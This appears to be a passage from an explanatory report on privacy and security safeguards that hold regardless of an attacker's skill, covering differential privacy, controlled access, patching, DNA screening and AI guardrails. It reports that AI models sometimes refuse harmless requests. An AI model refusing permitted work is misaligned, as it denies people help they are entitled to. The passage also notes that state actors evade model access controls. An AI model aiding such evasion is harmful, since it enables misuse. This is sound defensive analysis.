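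Differential privacy, devised in 2006, does not depend on the public's ignorance. Suppose that every month a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have a certain illness. The number falls from 113 to 112 in a month when only one patient left. A neighbour who knows that she left can work out just by subtracting that she had the illness.

To prevent this, the hospital can add a random number to each count. Its method M is differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set of possible results L,

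Pr[M(D) ∈ L] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ L]

Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon), known as the privacy budget, sets this limit, and smaller values give more privacy.

One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the hospital can meet the definition by drawing its noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε. Suppose the neighbour would otherwise put the chance that the patient was ill at 10%. One noisy count can multiply the odds, 1 to 9, by at most e^ε:

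| ε | Largest increase in the odds | Highest the neighbour's 10% can rise | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10.9% | 10 patients |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 1 patient |
| 5 | 148 times | 94% | 0.2 patients |

With ε at 0.1, the hospital might publish 119 one month and 104 the next, and the noise would hide a true fall of one patient. Each new statistic uses up more of the privacy budget because the ε values add up, according to teaching material from OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software. Ten counts at 0.1 each have a combined ε of 1.

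This calculation does not depend on who the neighbour is. A better analyst or AI model can draw better conclusions from the published number, but no conclusion can exceed the limit. The UN (2023) points out in a handbook for statistical agencies that the guarantee requires no assumptions about an attacker's computing power or outside knowledge. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) notes that practical cryptography assumes a weaker attacker. The guarantee holds even if the attacker also knows the method and the value of ε. The hospital has to keep only the original records and the random numbers secret.

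The guarantee covers only what the hospital publishes, so it does not help if somebody breaks in and copies the records. It also does not stop people from learning general facts. If a study finds that smokers get a disease more often, an insurer can apply that finding to a smoker who never took part.

A large ε can make the guarantee almost meaningless. OpenDP lists a value of 0.1 for Microsoft's estimates of broadband coverage, 1.0 for data on Wikipedia usage, and 19.61 for the census data that American states use to draw electoral districts. At 19.61, the formal limit allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 330 million. This is a worst case, and real attackers would probably learn far less, but an assessor who relies on that expectation is again judging what attackers can do.

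Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, suggest that the organisation first decide how large an increase in an attacker's odds it would tolerate, then calculate ε from that limit. For a single count like the hospital's, a limit of doubling the odds gives an ε of about 0.69. This seems a better way to choose ε, because most managers have no opinion about ε but can debate whether doubling the odds is acceptable.

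### The cost in accuracy

An average error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless. Gary Howarth, one of the scientists behind NIST's 2025 guidelines on differential privacy, says small groups may also need more noise because they stand out. He says there is "no simple answer" to how an organisation should balance privacy with usefulness.

When the Census Bureau announced in 2018 that it would use differential privacy, many people who relied on its data could not believe that it meant to alter the data, although it had been doing so since 1990. Lawsuits followed. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, declared in an order that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The bureau must now publish less detailed statistics, and withhold them if nothing else protects privacy.

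Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that this moves the bureau closer to its methods for the 1980 census. The bureau has called those methods insufficient, especially now that attackers have AI. Coarser statistics give an attacker less information, but they set no calculated limit on what an attacker can learn, and the attacker can still subtract one exact total from another. Their safety depends on what else the attacker knows and can do.

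### Controlling who sees the data

Differential privacy works best for statistics. It would not have protected the interviews Anthropic published, because enough noise to hide a scientist's research project would have made the transcripts useless. Thees and colleagues conclude from their experiment with location data that organisations should adopt methods with formal guarantees. That is sound advice for summaries, such as how many people travel between two districts, but harder to follow for a researcher who needs each person's route.

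The usual alternative is controlled access, in which researchers apply to use the data, sign an agreement and work in a secure environment where staff check results before releasing them. The researchers get accurate records, while an outsider, even with an excellent AI agent, has no data to analyse. The protection depends on the vetting, the staff and the security of the computers, all of which can fail. Researchers may also have to wait for approval.

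A hospital can revoke controlled access by closing a researcher's account, but it cannot recall a file once it is public. Controlled access can also be combined with noise addition, by letting researchers analyse exact records inside the secure environment and publish only results with noise added.

### Repairing, disconnecting and layering

In computer security, patching the flaw comes closest to a safeguard that works regardless of the attacker's skill. An installed patch stops an expert's exploit as well as a beginner's. Organisations used to have some time to install patches, because someone first had to study the flaw and write an exploit.

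Exploits can now be ready before an update reaches users, as they were in Epoch AI's browser test. The test covered only one type of software, so it does not show the typical interval between disclosure and attack.

Installing updates quickly still reduces risk. In the earlier example of ten unrepaired flaws, repairing eight would cut the chance of a successful attack from 89% to 36%. If staff can repair only a few at a time, they should probably start with systems that anyone on the internet can reach.

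Some systems do not need to be reachable from the public internet. Several of the South Korean break-ins went through supporting systems for employees and loan brokers. If a bank puts such a system behind a private connection, an attacker has to obtain access before human or AI skill can help. Under the Common Criteria, limited access can add more points to an attack's difficulty rating than the expertise required.

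For the flaws that remain, organisations rely on layers of defence. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 2.7%. If one administrator's password opens all three, that chance may be close to 30%. AI agents also weaken any layer that works mainly by making an attack tedious. Zero Energy had many standard defences, yet two models got through in every completed run. However, nobody was watching the network. A layer in which people notice an intruder and respond is therefore more useful than another obstacle of the same kind.

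Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, sees some progress in using AI to secure software, but thinks attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time.

### Biological materials and outbreaks

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known hazardous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Experts and beginners both have to pass these checks, so a model that explains laboratory work does not by itself make the checks easier to pass.

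Legal requirements for screening differ between countries and have been changing. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework tied screening to federal research funding, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 asking companies to screen.

Controls on dangerous organisms are older and firmer. American laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins must register, and their staff must pass a federal security check. British laboratories must notify the government of what they hold. If an attack requires a controlled material, the attacker must obtain it without AI's help, and their chance of success can be no higher than their chance of obtaining it.

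Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that compulsory DNA screening and stronger model safeguards would together cut the risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds. That figure covers both measures, so it does not show how much screening would achieve alone.

Countries can prepare for outbreaks without estimating the number or skill of potential attackers. If faster detection, protective equipment and vaccines halve the deaths in an average outbreak, they halve the expected deaths from attacks, however many attacks occur. They also help in natural and accidental outbreaks. The legally binding International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect and report outbreaks, although this does not guarantee that they can. Preparedness comes too late for the first victims, so it complements controls on materials but cannot replace them.

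### Guardrails restore part of the barrier

Guardrails on AI models do depend on the attacker's ignorance, because they work by withholding help from people who need it. A refusal leaves a beginner where he was before AI, while an expert loses less. Guardrails therefore restore some of the skill barrier rather than removing the need for it, and they do so only for models whose developers still control them.

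Rescorla calls guardrails modestly effective for models that run on the developer's computers, and describes a continuing contest between attack and defence. Because sophisticated users can turn to open models, he thinks efforts to manage misuse have to focus on its consequences. That is a good reason to invest in the safeguards above, but guardrails are still useful. They may stop a careless or impatient beginner, and they give everyone else time before open-weight models catch up.

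Developers of hosted models can also see what people ask for. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which users might have been supporting the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that an attack was near, but it said that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls", which suggests that guardrails are weakest against the people with the most resources.

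Thees and colleagues warn that people who use a local model to re-identify others would leave no record of it with a provider. An assessor can therefore count guardrails as partial protection against beginners who use hosted models, but should set a date to stop doing so.

Anthropic now restricts biological queries on its newest models and wants account and institutional evidence that a user is legitimate. This resembles controlled access to data and has similar drawbacks. Experiments on dangerous viruses can help scientists prepare for pandemics, and Anthropic acknowledges that intent is hard to determine. A filter strict enough to stop every suspicious request would also stop some useful research. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Rescorla notes that this gives people a reason to try again, which makes it harder to tell a persistent attacker from a frustrated student.

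### What excessive caution costs

An assessor who discovers that attackers' lack of skill no longer protects a system may rate every attack as likely. That mistake would harm people who depend on the data or the research.

The Commerce Department's order gives an idea of the harm that withholding data can do, although it was not a response to AI. APDU, an association of people who use public data, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* that the order has delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely. Beth Jarosz, quoted in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), warns that the Census Bureau may be unable to publish data on rural communities. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families expects damage to health research as well, in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods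 Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). The full extent of the harm is still unknown, since the department had not decided which statistics the order covers when the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) published a guide to it in September.

A rule that protects everybody equally well will leave small places with the worst statistics, because individuals are easiest to pick out there. These places also have the most to lose, since the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the census as the only reliable source of data for many small local governments.

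Withholding medical records can harm the patients it is meant to protect, for example if researchers take longer to discover a drug's side effects. In security, effort is scarce, so a company that spends its budget on an unlikely attack has less left for routine repairs.

### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

An assessor can make these trade-offs easier by calculating the probability of an attack at which a safeguard starts to be worthwhile:

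break-even probability = yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ (share of attacks it prevents × harm from one attack)

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to move a public dataset into a secure environment. Delays and administration would cost $200,000 a year, a successful attack would do $5 million of harm, and the move would prevent half of attacks. The break-even probability is 8% a year. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

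If the hospital had put the risk at 1% because few people could do the matching, and new evidence about AI agents raised the estimate to between 2% and 5%, its decision would still be right even though its original reasoning was wrong. If the new estimate were between 10% and 30%, the hospital should move the data. The assessor only needs enough evidence to tell whether the risk is above or below 8%.

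Measures against catastrophes break even at much lower probabilities. A measure that costs $100 million a year and would prevent half of all $1 trillion outbreaks pays for itself if the annual chance of such an outbreak is 0.02%. The forecasters who had seen Active Site's results put the chance of an outbreak on roughly that scale in 2028 at 0.2%, ten times as high. That favours the measure, although forecasters on this question disagree by far more than a factor of ten.

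Assessors can justify any expense by imagining a large enough harm. They can guard against this by asking for evidence when a safeguard is said to prevent, for example, half of attacks, and by favouring measures that are also useful against other threats. Even if novices turn out to be harmless, hospitals still need outbreak preparations for influenza, and companies need to fix security flaws to keep out skilled criminals.

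### When scarce skill is still a fair reason

An assessor can check how much a rating depends on attackers' skill by leaving out the points that depend on it. In the invented Common Criteria example, the attack scored 21 points. Without the points for time, expertise and knowledge of the product, it would score only 5, for access and equipment, and the product would fail at every level. In the version that needed custom-built equipment and a month of access, the attack would score 17, which is still Moderate. An assessor who needs to exclude only Enhanced-Basic attackers could accept that product without deciding how skilled they are.

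If the rating does change, the assessor needs positive evidence that the skill is still scarce. There is some for laboratory work, where only about one in twenty of Active Site's beginners completed the core tasks with AI, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Attacks on industrial plants may also require knowledge of a particular site that no model has. Rating such attacks lower is reasonable for now, as long as the assessor looks for newer trials. The evidence suggests that skill is no longer scarce for exploiting neglected computers or matching detailed free text with public sources.

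How long the judgement has to hold also matters. The owner of an online system can rely on few attackers having the skill to break in this quarter, test the newest AI agent against the system next quarter, and disconnect the system if the agent succeeds. A hospital that publishes patients' records has to be right about every attacker for as long as the patients could be harmed, including attackers who use models that don't exist yet.
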